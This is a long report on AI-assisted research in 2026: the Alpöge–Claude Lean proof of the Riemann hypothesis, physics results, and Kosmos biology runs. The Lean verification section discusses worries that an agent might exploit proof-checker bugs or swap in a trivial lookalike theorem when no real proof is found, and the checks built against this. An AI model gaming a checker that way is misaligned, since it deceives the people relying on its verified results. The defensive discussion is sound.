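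The reasoning summaries have a similar weakness. Leech and colleagues object to calling them "reasoning traces" because they are compressed accounts of what the model tried. Readers cannot tell from them how many approaches failed or whether the decisive idea came in the first ten minutes. Full records would help show whether the model used its later hours to build on earlier work or to try something else.

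AGMAI complained about the writing and said that laboratories should use their own models to search for related literature and produce papers with clear introductions and precise statements, instead of leaving this work to mathematicians. It warned against wordy reasoning and non-standard terminology. OpenAI did not defend the quality of its papers and committed to improving later ones.

OpenAI defended its use of closed models, saying it needed to keep evaluating internal models on mathematics and other sciences to develop better research tools, and that it was working towards releasing this model responsibly. This explains why OpenAI tests its models, but it does not help mathematicians who want to repeat the work or explore its consequences with the same system. Releasing the model would resolve much of that complaint and let outsiders test whether the 9% success rate holds on problems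 they choose.

### The time needed to read the results

More than three dozen mathematicians spoke to The Verge, and Signal Desk reports that they used words such as "overwhelming" and "unprecedented". Scientific American expected mathematicians to need months to understand the papers and decide which contained new ideas. Lean can make checking the proofs faster, but it cannot show why a proof works or whether its method would be useful elsewhere.

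At three hours each, the 372 results used about 1,100 hours of ChatGPT Pro computing. If one expert spent a 40-hour week on each of the 722 papers, reading them all would take almost 29,000 hours, or about 14 years without holidays. Many experts can share the work, and some papers need less than a week, but the 199-page paper on the zeta function could take a specialist much longer.

AGMAI proposes that laboratories fund much of this work without directing it. It argues from the norm that authors should understand, check and take responsibility for their papers, and says that a laboratory that cannot do this must help others reach that understanding. Two weeks after the release, 32 mathematicians met at Harvard to discuss wider changes. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that subject experts guide the building of reusable formal libraries.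 It also recommends that universities adjust their incentives as the relative value of different kinds of scholarly work changes, and begin reforming how they review research and hire mathematicians. It acknowledges that these reforms may temporarily give academic staff even more work.

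## Six weeks of guided work on the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. An argument in OpenAI's October release contributed to the proof. Most of OpenAI's results had each come from a single prompt, whereas Alpöge worked with Claude for about six weeks and gave it mathematical direction. The proof is correct, but nobody yet understands all of it, and commentators disagree about how much of it depended on Alpöge.

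### The hypothesis

The Riemann zeta function starts as the sum

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + …

This sum has a finite value when the real part of *s* is above 1, and mathematicians extend the function to every other complex number except *s* = 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. According to the hypothesis, every other zero has real part 1/2. Neither Claude's August theorem nor OpenAI's October theorem had ruled out all exceptions.

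Alpöge and Claude also proved the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet *L*-functions, such as 1 − 1/3^*s* + 1/5^*s* − 1/7^*s* + …. This hypothesis states that every zero of these functions with real part between 0 and 1 has real part 1/2. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) notes that mathematicians often use the name "generalised Riemann hypothesis" for a claim about broader families of functions, which this proof does not cover.

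### Forty-one days

Alpöge's four-page announcement includes a timeline that Claude compiled afterwards. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, the timeline runs 41 days, from OpenAI's release on 6 October to the generalised hypothesis on 16 November.

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 6 October | OpenAI releases an argument that uses a determinant, a single number calculated from a square table of numbers |
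| 9 October | Alpöge and Claude find that certain values connected with elliptic curves are divisible by high powers of primes |
| 19 October | They have a short new proof for a simpler version of the problem |
| 20 October | They settle on a particular sum over the primes |
| 16 November | They have a proof of the generalised hypothesis |
| 20 November | Alpöge releases the proof as Lean code |

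Some accounts describe a longer effort. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, writes that the two worked together for months. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, says Quanta Magazine also reported months of repeated, expert-guided work. Alpöge had worked with Claude for months, but on many subjects, including elliptic curves and fluid equations. The timeline for this proof begins with a paper that became public on 6 October, so six weeks is the better figure for the successful route. Claude reconstructed the timeline later and may have left out earlier failed attempts.

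Neither Alpöge nor Anthropic has disclosed the computing power, number of tokens, number of agents, or cost involved. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Claude ever worked on the proof for days without a break, or how many short sessions took place over the six weeks.

The Lean code is about 17 million lines long. The two Fermat runs used about 460 and 1,050 output tokens per line. At those rates, writing this code would take between 8 and 18 billion tokens, or $400,000 to $900,000 at $50 per million. This rough estimate excludes the cost of searching for the proof. It may also be too high for the code, because a later version of the proof needed less than 1% as many lines.

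### Turning zeros into waves

The proof works with a sum over the primes and reaches the zeros through it. Let Λ(*n*) be log *p* if *n* is a power of a prime *p*, and 0 otherwise. The basic sum is

*G*(*y*) = Σ Λ(*n*)(*y*/*n* − 1) − *y* log *y* + (1 + γ)*y*,

where *n* runs from 1 to *y* and γ is about 0.577. The last two terms subtract the expected value, so *G*(*y*) measures how far the primes stray from it.

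Each zero of the zeta function adds a wave to *G*(*y*) whose height grows like *y*^β, where β is the zero's real part. Under the hypothesis, all the waves grow like √*y*, and together they keep *G*(*y*) within about 0.05√*y* of a constant. A zero with real part 0.8, which the October theorem still allowed, would eventually cause much larger swings. At *y* = 10^20, ignoring constant factors, its wave would be 10^16 high, a million times higher than the wave from a zero on the line.

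A wave rises as much as it falls, so it is enough to show that *G*(*y*) never goes far above √*y*. A theorem of Edmund Landau makes this precise when many waves overlap. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide to the Lean code, explains that the proof sets this upper limit on a weighted combination of several such sums. The limit only has to hold on ranges from *Y* to *Y*^(3/2), for arbitrarily large *Y*. That rules out every zero to the right of the line, and since the zeros are symmetric about the line, there are none to the left either.

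Mathematicians understood this last part well already. The difficulty was in proving the upper limit.

### From Stepanov's argument to chains of theta lifts

Alpöge started from what he calls a toy setting, in which finite number systems replace the whole numbers. André Weil proved the hypothesis's counterpart in that setting in the 1940s. *The Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a survey of the subject, treats Weil's theorem as the first of the theories that grew out of Riemann's question.

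In this setting the hypothesis limits the number of solutions to an equation. One example is *y*² = *x*³ + *ax* + *b*, with solutions counted modulo a prime *p*, which means keeping only remainders after division by *p*. Apart from some degenerate equations, the number of solutions must be within 2√*p* of *p*, so for *p* near 10,000 it is between about 9,800 and 10,200.

Sergei Stepanov found a simpler way to prove such limits in 1969. The idea is to build a polynomial that is zero at every solution, and zero *m* times over, in the way that (*x* − 3)² is zero twice at *x* = 3. The number *m* is called the multiplicity. A polynomial cannot have more zeros than its degree, even counting repeats. Suppose, to simplify, that there are *N* solutions and the polynomial has degree *mp* + 2*p*. Then

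*mN* ≤ *mp* + 2*p*, so *N* ≤ *p* + 2*p*/*m*.

The limit is a useless 3*p* when *m* = 1, but setting *m* = √*p* lowers it to *p* + 2√*p*, which is as good as the hypothesis requires.

The same trick does not carry over directly to ordinary primes. Mathematicians detect a repeated zero by differentiating, and there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. Alpöge recognised that the OpenAI argument he noticed in October used a determinant much as Stepanov used a polynomial, but with a multiplicity of only one. The argument was not prominent in the release because another argument there gave a stronger result.

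By 19 October he also had a new, very short proof for the toy setting. It relies on an equation of the form *A* = *B* + *R*. Because *A* and *B* must have opposite signs, neither can be larger in size than *R*. A good limit on the remainder *R* therefore limits *B*, the quantity of interest, without any detailed knowledge of *A*. Alpöge planned to adapt both ideas to the ordinary primes.

The replacement for multiplicity came from automorphic forms, a class of highly symmetric functions that includes the modular forms in Wiles's proof. A theta lift turns an automorphic form with one set of symmetries into one with a different set. It uses a theta function, which in the simplest case is a sum of powers whose exponents are square numbers, such as 1 + 2*q* + 2*q*⁴ + 2*q*⁹ + …. Alpöge and Claude found a determinant made from automorphic forms that behaved as if it had multiplicity two. They then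 saw that they could raise the multiplicity by using the result of one lift as the input to the next.

Claude suggested that this chain should have √*X* lifts for a sum over primes up to *X*, which means 1,000 lifts for a sum up to a million. Stepanov's argument uses the same square root, and in hindsight it looks like the natural choice. Alpöge still singles it out as the idea most likely to astonish other mathematicians.

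The proof then sets an upper and a lower limit on the size of one determinant. The largest terms in the two limits are equal, so they cancel, leaving an upper limit on the sum over primes. Roughly speaking, the primes come in through divisibility. A determinant that is divisible by high powers of many primes has to be large, just as a positive whole number divisible by both 2^10 and 3^5 must be at least 248,832. If the sum over primes were too big, the determinant would have to exceed its upper limit. *The Extended Riemann Hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions of totally real fields* (Axiom Math, 2026) gives a short account of the argument and extends the method to further functions.

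Proving both limits takes a huge amount of existing theory. According to Torres's summaries, Terence Tao's first impression was that the proof draws on much of the Langlands program, a broad set of links between number theory and automorphic forms, and the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said that it uses most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

### What Alpöge credits to himself and to Claude

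Alpöge takes credit for the overall direction. He recognised the link to Stepanov, decided to combine the two ideas from the toy setting, and looked for the determinant that would make them work for ordinary primes. He says he "guided us to the right situation", after which Claude began to surprise him.

Alpöge credits Claude with the length of the chain and with dozens of other ideas near the end, when, he says, it far outpaced him. Claude also had the technical knowledge to carry out plans that he describes as vague intuitions. He admits he has little mastery of the more advanced automorphic forms in the proof, and his descriptions of some of those steps paraphrase a summary Claude wrote.

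All of this comes from what one participant, Alpöge, recalled within days of finishing. He had good reason to be generous to Claude, since he was an admiring collaborator and works for the company that makes it. But his account of his own limits is believable, because a mathematician announcing the most famous result in the field would not usually say that he cannot yet explain parts of it.

### Four tests for a Lean proof

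The released code has 175,187 files and no comments. Maier reports that volunteers counted about 819,000 theorems and lemmas in it. Nobody could read it in a day, but the day after its release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that it proves the Riemann hypothesis. They applied four tests that Kevin Buzzard had described eight days earlier in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how the proof passed each test.

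1. The formal statement must mean what mathematicians mean. Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had checked carefully.
2. The code must compile. Dozens of people compiled it without errors, and their computers produced the same exported proof.
3. The code must prove that statement and not a lookalike. A programmer could, for example, change an earlier definition so that a theorem with the right name became trivial. Volunteers put Mathlib's statement in a separate file that used none of Alpöge's code, and two independent tools confirmed that his theorem matched it exactly.
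4. The proof must be valid and not exploit a bug in Lean. Lean's own kernel accepted it, as did several checkers that other people had written in different programming languages.

The first test is usually the hardest to automate, but here people had done the work before the proof existed. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code, shows that the whole claim fits in two files. One states four versions of the result, and the other proves them and Mathlib's own statement by citing theorems from the remaining 175,185 files. The other three tests mostly take computer time, which many people can contribute at once.

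The fourth test had become more important during 2026. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes how AI models became very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, which led to a short spike in bug discoveries. Some people worried that an agent might exploit a bug when it could not find a real proof. Breitner had never seen an agent try this unasked, but had just built a checker called con-leche that comes with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that it cannot accept a false result. Con-leche and a similar program, con-ron, both accepted Alpöge's proof. The volunteers ran the checkers on an exported copy of the proof that could not execute any code, in case the original files contained something malicious.

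Some slower checks continued after the certificate. On the morning of 22 November, Maier was still waiting for Lean's default kernel to finish checking the full exported proof, although Lean had already accepted every file individually. Buzzard was also waiting for a final comparison. No checker rejected the proof, and Andrew Sutherland of MIT put the chance of anything "fishy" at approximately zero.

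A shorter version removed most of the remaining doubt. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 76,000 lines. They posted it on 25 November, and by the next day it had passed the full comparison and all six kernels on computers at the University of Waterloo.

By contrast, Buzzard wrote in November that nobody had systematically applied these tests to OpenAI's October results. Until someone has run them on a released Lean file, that file is weaker evidence than the certificate for the Riemann hypothesis.

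### Knowing that it is true without knowing why

Alpöge did not publish a conventional paper. He said a written version had passed 250,000 pages and it would be inappropriate to post something so unreadable, but days later he called the length a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real figure as 60,000 pages and reports that Alpöge suspects most of the material is unnecessary. The 76,000-line version suggests he is right, but shorter code is not necessarily easier to understand.

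Rubinstein has been writing a guide in the style of an ordinary mathematics paper, with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini. The guide had reached 265 pages by 22 November. It derives the hypothesis from the main upper bound on the sum over primes, and reduces that bound to 13 further statements, none of which it proves outright. Readers can follow the final steps, but they still have to trust Lean for the hardest part.

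Brian Conrad, a number theorist, called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that Alpöge did not fully understand. Conrad had been reading a 940-page draft by a former student, Alessandro Masullo, who had been working on a different proof without AI. Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted the draft a year earlier than planned, on the day of Alpöge's announcement. Within about eight hours, people using AI models had reported problems in it, and Masullo says it is far from ready.

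In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist and blogger Persiflage (2026) disagrees with Conrad and asks whether Alpöge should have thrown the proof away. In the past, a proof could exist only if its author understood it, but now it can exist without that understanding. Persiflage at first compared Alpöge to someone who finds a book containing the proof and takes it off the shelf, then accepted a reader's objection that the comparison gave Alpöge too little agency.

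Releasing the code early was probably better for understanding than waiting. It let Rubinstein start on a guide the next day and let others look for shorter arguments. Axiom Math posted its extension nine days after the announcement. That paper is also evidence against Marcus's early view that nobody had yet found a new technique in the proof, since it applies the proof's chains of lifts to a wider class of functions. It takes three published theorems as given, and Lean has checked the deduction from them.

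### How much Claude needed Alpöge

Marcus argues that a brilliant mathematician drove the work, and that current AI could not have proved the hypothesis alone if someone had just typed "Solve Riemann". The record clearly supports the claim that Claude did not do it alone. Alpöge chose the starting point, the analogy and the kind of object to look for, which greatly narrowed the search.

There is little evidence either way on whether Claude *could* have done it alone. Claude's August run failed, but it was small and came two months before OpenAI released the determinant argument. OpenAI's agents also worked on the hypothesis in September, until staff moved them to Navier–Stokes. Neither attempt gave a model the same starting material and six weeks to work on it.

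Other commentators see the proof as a warning about what models will soon do without help. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, who expects the same methods to work for anything people can test definitively, including better AI. Häggström (2026) argues in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* that mathematical ability has much in common with the ability to do AI research, and thinks models may be able to start improving themselves within months.

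The record gives this view some support. If Alpöge's account is right, Claude supplied a central idea as well as calculations, and its share of the work grew as the mathematics moved beyond Alpöge's expertise. The record does not show that Claude could have picked the right direction in October, or that models will make similar progress in AI research, where an experiment may take weeks and has no equivalent of a Lean certificate.

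Persiflage does not know how much of Alpöge's success comes from skill with AI and how much from access to better models and more computing power, but assumes that both matter. Anthropic could learn more by giving OpenAI's October papers and the statement of the hypothesis to a model trained before the announcement. If the model failed, researchers could add Alpöge's suggestions one at a time until it succeeded. This would show which suggestions mattered, although each trial might be very expensive.

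### What forecasters expected

Few people expected a proof in 2026. Days before the announcement, the central estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus was 2035, and in July it had been in the 2040s. Mowshowitz notes that many forecasters there do not constantly update their forecasts, so their real expectations were probably somewhat earlier than 2035.

Tao was more pessimistic. In a podcast about five weeks before the announcement, he said AI still could not touch the problem and suggested that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050, according to Zador's *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*. In March he had said that such a problem would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas. Zador reports that the proof needed no new type of mathematics, as far as mathematicians can tell. The proof may well count as a new connection, since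 it reproduces Stepanov's multiplicity with chains of theta lifts.

In August, James Maynard warned in Scientific American that Claude's zeta theorem did not provide a way to prove the full hypothesis. That warning has held up better, because the November proof used a different approach.

Claude did no better than the human forecasters. When someone asked it for the chance of a proof in a 40-day window, it answered 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. At a constant rate, 0.05% every 40 days is less than half a percent a year, far lower than the Metaculus estimate implied. Claude later recognised it should have treated the question itself as a sign that a proof might already exist.

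One explanation is that the hypothesis was easier than everyone thought. Häggström cites a reply by Nate Soares, another writer on AI risk, who accepts this but suggests that finding much more efficient AI algorithms may also be easier than people think. Within a week of the announcement, the market price implied a probability above 50% that someone would settle P versus NP before 2028, up from 5%. Mowshowitz considers the rise an overreaction but thinks 5% had been too low.

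## Runs in physics and biology

Physicists and biologists have no equivalent of the Lean checks that confirmed the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A physicist can check a theoretical calculation line by line, but an error-free calculation may still rest on false assumptions. In biology, even a persuasive argument is only a hypothesis until someone tests it on cells, animals or patients.

The runs have also been shorter. The two with the best published records lasted about 12 hours each. The most ambitious AI-assisted physics paper of late 2026 took many months, but a physicist exchanged messages with the model throughout.

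### A formula for gluons

Gluons are the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. To predict how they interact, physicists calculate an amplitude, which gives the probability of a particular outcome. Each gluon has one of two spin orientations, called positive and negative helicity. According to a standard textbook argument, the amplitude is zero if one gluon has negative helicity and all the others have positive helicity, at least in calculations that keep only the simplest diagrams.

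OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026) announced an exception, which four academic physicists and Kevin Weil of OpenAI described in a paper. The textbook argument assumes that the gluons' directions and energies have no special alignment. The researchers identified an alignment for which the argument fails, and worked out the amplitudes by hand for up to six gluons. The expressions were very complicated, and their complexity grows faster than exponentially with the number of gluons. GPT-5.2 Pro simplified them, found a pattern and conjectured a formula for any number of gluons.

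A pattern in the first few cases can be misleading. Joining every pair of points on a circle with straight lines divides the inside into at most 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions for one to five points, but 31 for six. The gluon formula therefore needed a proof. An internal version of GPT-5.2, running in a scaffold, arrived at the same formula and proved it in roughly 12 hours.

The researchers then confirmed that the formula satisfies the Berends–Giele recursion, a standard method that builds each amplitude from those for fewer particles. A formula that has the right starting values and satisfies the recursion is correct for every number of gluons. They also checked that the formula behaves correctly when one particle's energy approaches zero.

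People guided this work by choosing the problem, finding the alignment and calculating the first cases, which gave the models a precise target and an easy way to recognise success. Nima Arkani-Hamed of the Institute for Advanced Study thought the example especially well suited to AI, because complicated expressions in this field often have simple equivalents. *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026), a roundup from the rival laboratory Anthropic, called the result genuinely new but raised the question of how far the method would generalise.

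In March, OpenAI's *Extending single-minus amplitudes to gravitons* (2026) reported that single-minus amplitudes can be nonzero for gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity, as well as for gluons. According to MarketNews, a news site, the team gave ChatGPT a simple prompt asking it to repeat the gluon research for gravitons, and it wrote 110 pages over about a day of exchanges. The gluon paper served as a template, so the result is weaker evidence that a model could find a method for an unfamiliar problem.

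Models can be much faster when the answer is already known. Alex Lupsasca, one of the physicists on both papers, says in Latent Space's *Doing Vibe Physics* that GPT-5 reproduced one of his best earlier papers in 30 minutes. However, the model may have seen the published result in training.

### The Standard Model on a grid

The Standard Model describes the known elementary particles and every fundamental force except gravity. Physicists usually calculate with it by treating interactions as small corrections. This method fails for the proton's mass, which comes mostly from the motion and interactions of the quarks and gluons inside the proton. Physicists have calculated that mass by replacing continuous space and time with a grid of points, called a lattice, on which a computer can handle strong interactions directly.

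Nobody had put the whole Standard Model on a lattice. The weak force treats left-handed and right-handed particles differently, but the most natural way to place a left-handed particle on a lattice also creates an unwanted right-handed partner. An existing technique removes the partner but needs a rule for a quantity called the phase, and finding a rule that works for the whole model had been an open problem for more than 25 years.

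In October 2026 Nathaniel Craig of the University of California, Santa Barbara, a visiting scientist at OpenAI, proposed a solution. Newsroom America's *Physicist Proposes Candidate Lattice Definition of the Standard Model* (2026) reports that Craig had a strategy but could not prove that it worked in every case, and that GPT-6 Astra took the lead on the detailed proof. Levent Alpöge and Claude had divided their work on the Riemann hypothesis in a similar way. Craig's account, OpenAI's *A step toward defining the Standard Model on a lattice*, calls the result a candidate definition. Other physicists can check it by reading the proof, because the question is what follows from a theory they already accept.

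### Four hundred million tokens on quantum gravity

A paper that proposes a new theory is much harder to judge. General relativity describes gravity as the curvature of space and time, and physicists have been trying for about a century to reconcile it with quantum theory. *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone* (Chandrasekaran, 2026), which appeared on 25 November 2026, claims to do so. Its acknowledgements credit GPT-6 Astra with helping to develop several calculations and proofs in "back and forth collaboration" over many months, using about 400 million tokens. Even if all were output tokens, they would cost only $20,000 at Astra's public price.

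Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist at Stanford, starts from surfaces traced out by light rays, where the equations that restrict the possible gravitational fields are easier to solve. Chandrasekaran solves them first and then turns what is left into a quantum theory.

The paper compares the theory with what physicists already expect. It reproduces a correction to the entropy of black holes that Ashoke Sen had calculated by a different method, and it claims to recover Einstein's equations, with the first quantum corrections, in the appropriate limit. A correct theory has to pass such tests, but passing them is weaker evidence when the right answer is already available to the author and the model, since they can keep adjusting an argument until it gives that answer.

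The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim thinks that the paper does not come close to establishing a quantum theory of gravity. Oppenheim (2026), in *Has AI come for quantum gravity?*, accepts that the classical part looks sound but makes three specific objections:

- The entropy calculation relies on a claim that a region of space and time has a finite number of independent quantum states. The proof of that claim assumes that a certain sum over states is finite, which is close to assuming the conclusion.
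- The theory should have the symmetry of general relativity, in which the choice of coordinates makes no difference. The paper takes this as an axiom and does not show that any theory satisfies its axioms.
- The argument for recovering Einstein's equations uses an energy operator that the paper never constructs.

Oppenheim also asked a group of Claude agents to list known obstacles to this type of theory and check how the paper handled them. They listed 21 and judged that the paper solved one minor obstacle, sidestepped seven, avoided six by assumption and did not mention the other seven. This count is weaker evidence than the three objections, because Oppenheim did not check every detail of the agents' work. He also works on a competing approach to gravity.

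Faisal (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra Helped Write a Quantum Gravity Theory* that physicists disagree about whether the theory holds up, and notes that Chandrasekaran also works on OpenAI's reasoning team. If Oppenheim's objections are right, months of work with a strong model left gaps in the central argument. In a Lean proof, any assumptions used to fill those gaps would have to appear in the theorem's statement or its list of axioms, where readers could see them. Lean could not check whether the theory describes real gravity.

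Oppenheim objects partly to the choice of approach, since the original version of this programme stalled in the 1980s. Other physicists have a similar worry. Estadão's *Físicos correm contra a IA para resolver mistérios do Universo* reports that an OpenAI agent correctly answered 49 of 50 unpublished problems set by experts, but that researchers think machines still lack the taste to choose worthwhile questions. OpenAI has continued to apply its models to physics, and its announcement in late October included new results in the field, according to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*.

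### Kosmos and its 12-hour runs

In biology, the best-documented long runs come from Kosmos, a system that searches existing datasets for new findings. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) explain that a scientist supplies a dataset and a research objective, and the system then works in cycles for up to 12 hours. In each cycle, it gives up to ten tasks to agents that analyse data or read the literature. It stores summaries of their results in a shared record, which it uses to choose the next tasks. On average, the agents write 42,000 lines of code and read 1,500 papers per run. Each run produces three or four reports in which every statement cites code or a paper.

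Edison Scientific, the company behind Kosmos, says that a 20-cycle run does about six months of a researcher's work, based on the average estimate of academic groups that collaborated on the project. A second estimate is about 700 hours, or four months, allowing 15 minutes for each of the 1,500 papers and two hours for each of 166 data analyses. Both figures measure how long people would have taken to do the same work, but people might not have chosen to read 1,500 papers.

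The groups' estimates also suggest diminishing returns. The equivalent human time only about doubled as Kosmos went from cycle 5 to cycle 20. The groups reported that the number of valuable findings kept rising over the same range.

Mitchener and colleagues measured accuracy by asking experts to check 102 statements from three reports without seeing the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

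| Type of statement | Accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Based on data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Based on the literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation combining the two | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

The interpretations matter most, because a new idea about a disease is an interpretation of data and earlier research. They were also the least reliable, but there were only 19 of them, so their true accuracy rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. Mitchener and colleagues think Kosmos tends to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones.

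Each discovery Kosmos describes contains about 25 claims. At 79.4% accuracy, about five of these would be wrong, and if errors were independent, the chance that all 25 were right would be 0.3%. Many errors may not affect the conclusion, but a scientist has to find them to know whether they do. No automatic method can reliably judge whether a claim is accurate, new and important, so a 12-hour run can leave experts with a lot of checking.

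### Seven findings, three already known

Mitchener and colleagues present seven findings. Three reproduced other researchers' results, which the team included to test the system. Two added support to existing ideas, and one was a new way to work out the order of events in Alzheimer's disease. Only one was a new biological explanation that the people who collected the data had missed.

That finding concerns the entorhinal cortex, one of the first parts of the brain that Alzheimer's disease affects. Using data on gene activity in mice aged 6 to 28 months, Kosmos found that neurons there made less of one flippase as the mice aged. Flippases are enzymes that help keep a certain fatty molecule on the inside of a cell's membrane. When the molecule appears on the outside, it acts as an "eat me" signal to the brain's immune cells. Kosmos checked whether other flippases made up for the loss and found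 that nine more had declined too. It therefore proposed that old neurons lose their flippases, display the signal and are more likely to die.

The team found the same changes, though smaller, in another group's mouse data, and a similar trend in data from people with Alzheimer's disease. These results make it less likely that the pattern was an accident of one dataset, but a correlation doesn't establish the cause. A direct test would be to restore the flippases in ageing mice and see whether more neurons survive.

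Other findings were partly wrong or went beyond the data. Kosmos linked the protein SOD2 to reduced heart scarring, and 31 of the 32 proteins it listed as relevant were also on a list produced by people. But it explained the link with a genetic variant at a binding site that current databases do not predict.

In a study of cooled mouse brains, Kosmos tried to rule out the possibility that cells were making certain molecules from scratch. That requires knowing how fast the molecules form, but the dataset recorded only how much of each was present at one moment, so a longer run on the same data could not have settled the question.

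Kosmos did better with measurements from solar cell manufacturing. It found that the cells' current fell as the concentration of solvent vapour rose. Nobody had reported this before, and the researchers who had collected the data confirmed it.

### An outside audit

In *When AI Does Science*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025), two researchers outside the company, checked three hypotheses that Kosmos had proposed about radiation and cancer. They repeated each analysis, then reran it thousands of times with randomly chosen genes. If random genes often did as well as the ones Kosmos had picked, there was little reason to believe the hypothesis. The table has four rows because one hypothesis involved two genes.

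| What Kosmos proposed | Result | Random choices that did at least as well |
|---|---|---|
| Activity of DNA repair genes predicts the response of p53, a protein that suppresses tumours | Correlation of −0.40 in four cell lines | 75.6% |
| The gene OGT predicts how strongly radiation turns down one group of genes | Correlation of 0.23 in 16 cell lines | 34.1% |
| The gene CDO1 predicts how strongly radiation turns up another group | Correlation of 0.70 in 16 cell lines | 0.39% |
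| A score from 12 genes predicts the return of prostate cancer | Ranks pairs of patients correctly 61% of the time | 1.7% for ranking, 37% for the size of the effect |

Nusrat and Nusrat rejected the first hypothesis, considered the CDO1 result well supported, and called the 12-gene score plausible but uncertain. They suspect that the score mainly reflects how fast cells divide, which many other sets of genes would also capture.

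Even the CDO1 result needs a further test. In a dataset of 20,000 genes, about 78 (0.39%) would have correlations at least as strong. If Kosmos chose CDO1 by searching all the genes for strong correlations, the gene would look exceptional in this audit whether or not it affected the response to radiation. Nusrat and Nusrat acknowledge that they used the same data as Kosmos, so new cell lines would provide a fairer test.

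### How much time faster reasoning can save

Mathematicians can often check a candidate answer almost immediately. Zitnik (2026) points out in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that each test in biomedicine is slow, costly and only partly informative. This limits the benefit of faster reasoning.

Suppose reasoning takes up a share *r* of a project's time and experiments take up the rest. If reasoning becomes *s* times as fast and nothing else changes, the whole project becomes

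1 / ((1 − *r*) + *r*/*s*)

times as fast. As *s* grows without limit, this approaches 1/(1 − *r*). Computer engineers know the formula as Amdahl's law.

| Share of time spent reasoning | Speed of project with reasoning 10 times as fast | With instant reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.10 times | 1.11 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 5 times |

If reasoning were instant, a 50-week project with 5 weeks of reasoning and 45 weeks of experiments would still take 45 weeks, a saving of only 10%. A project with 40 weeks of reasoning and 10 weeks of experiments would take 10 weeks. The gluon paper needed no experiments, so the time it took depended mainly on how quickly the models could find the result and people could check it.

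### Whether better reasoning means fewer experiments

The formula assumes that researchers do the same experiments as before, but better reasoning might help them choose more informative ones. If the 45 weeks of experiments consist of five nine-week rounds, and better choices make two rounds unnecessary, the experiments take 27 weeks. With instant reasoning, the project is then almost twice as fast, a much larger gain than from faster reasoning alone. The number of rounds matters more than the number of tests because a laboratory can often run many tests at the same time.

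The quality of hypotheses matters in the same way. If one hypothesis in ten is true, a laboratory needs ten tests on average to find a true one. If one in five is true, it needs five. Producing many more hypotheses of the same quality doesn't change this average and mostly lengthens the laboratory's queue of tests.

Experiments can also mislead. Suppose 10 of 1,000 hypotheses are true, and a quick test passes 80% of true hypotheses and 5% of false ones. It will pass 8 true hypotheses and about 50 false ones. Testing those 58 again with an independent experiment of the same quality leaves about 6 true and 2 or 3 false. Biologists can get reliable results by repeating unreliable tests in this way, but it takes time.

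There is some evidence that reasoning can replace experiments. Kosmos produced the flippase hypothesis from existing data. The audit is another example. Comparing a claim with random genes needs no laboratory work, and it would have given researchers good reason not to pursue two of the four claims. But Kosmos had not screened out those two claims itself, and a laboratory that trusted its reports could have wasted months on them.

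Google has tried connecting agents to a real laboratory. Google Research's *Grounding AI agents in biological reality* describes the work, and 张 (2026) summarises it in a Chinese newspaper report, *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试*. The agents designed molecules, planned experiments for a liquid-handling robot, read the results and changed their next designs. In one search involving the protein myoglobin, the system appeared to have found better molecules until a control experiment showed that they did not really recognise the target. It changed its design rules, and the next round gave better results.

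The system needed the experiment to discover its mistake. To find out whether such agents reduce the number of rounds, researchers would have to give the same search to agents and experienced biologists and count the rounds each took.

### Simulation and automated laboratories

Simulation can replace some experiments when scientists know the underlying laws and a computer can solve the equations accurately enough, as in the calculation of the proton's mass. For most questions about living cells, nobody has a complete set of equations, and computer predictions often fail in the laboratory, as 张 notes. A longer run could explore a simulation more thoroughly, but it would also find more answers that depend on the simulation's mistakes, just as a scored search finds loopholes in its scoring program.

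Google's system mainly simulates the equipment. It keeps a digital copy of the workbench that records the position of the robot's arm, the liquid in each container and the supply of pipette tips. Before the robot acts, the software checks that the robot will not hit anything, draw up air or use the wrong container. These checks can prevent failed experiments, but the simulation can't predict whether a molecule will bind to its target.

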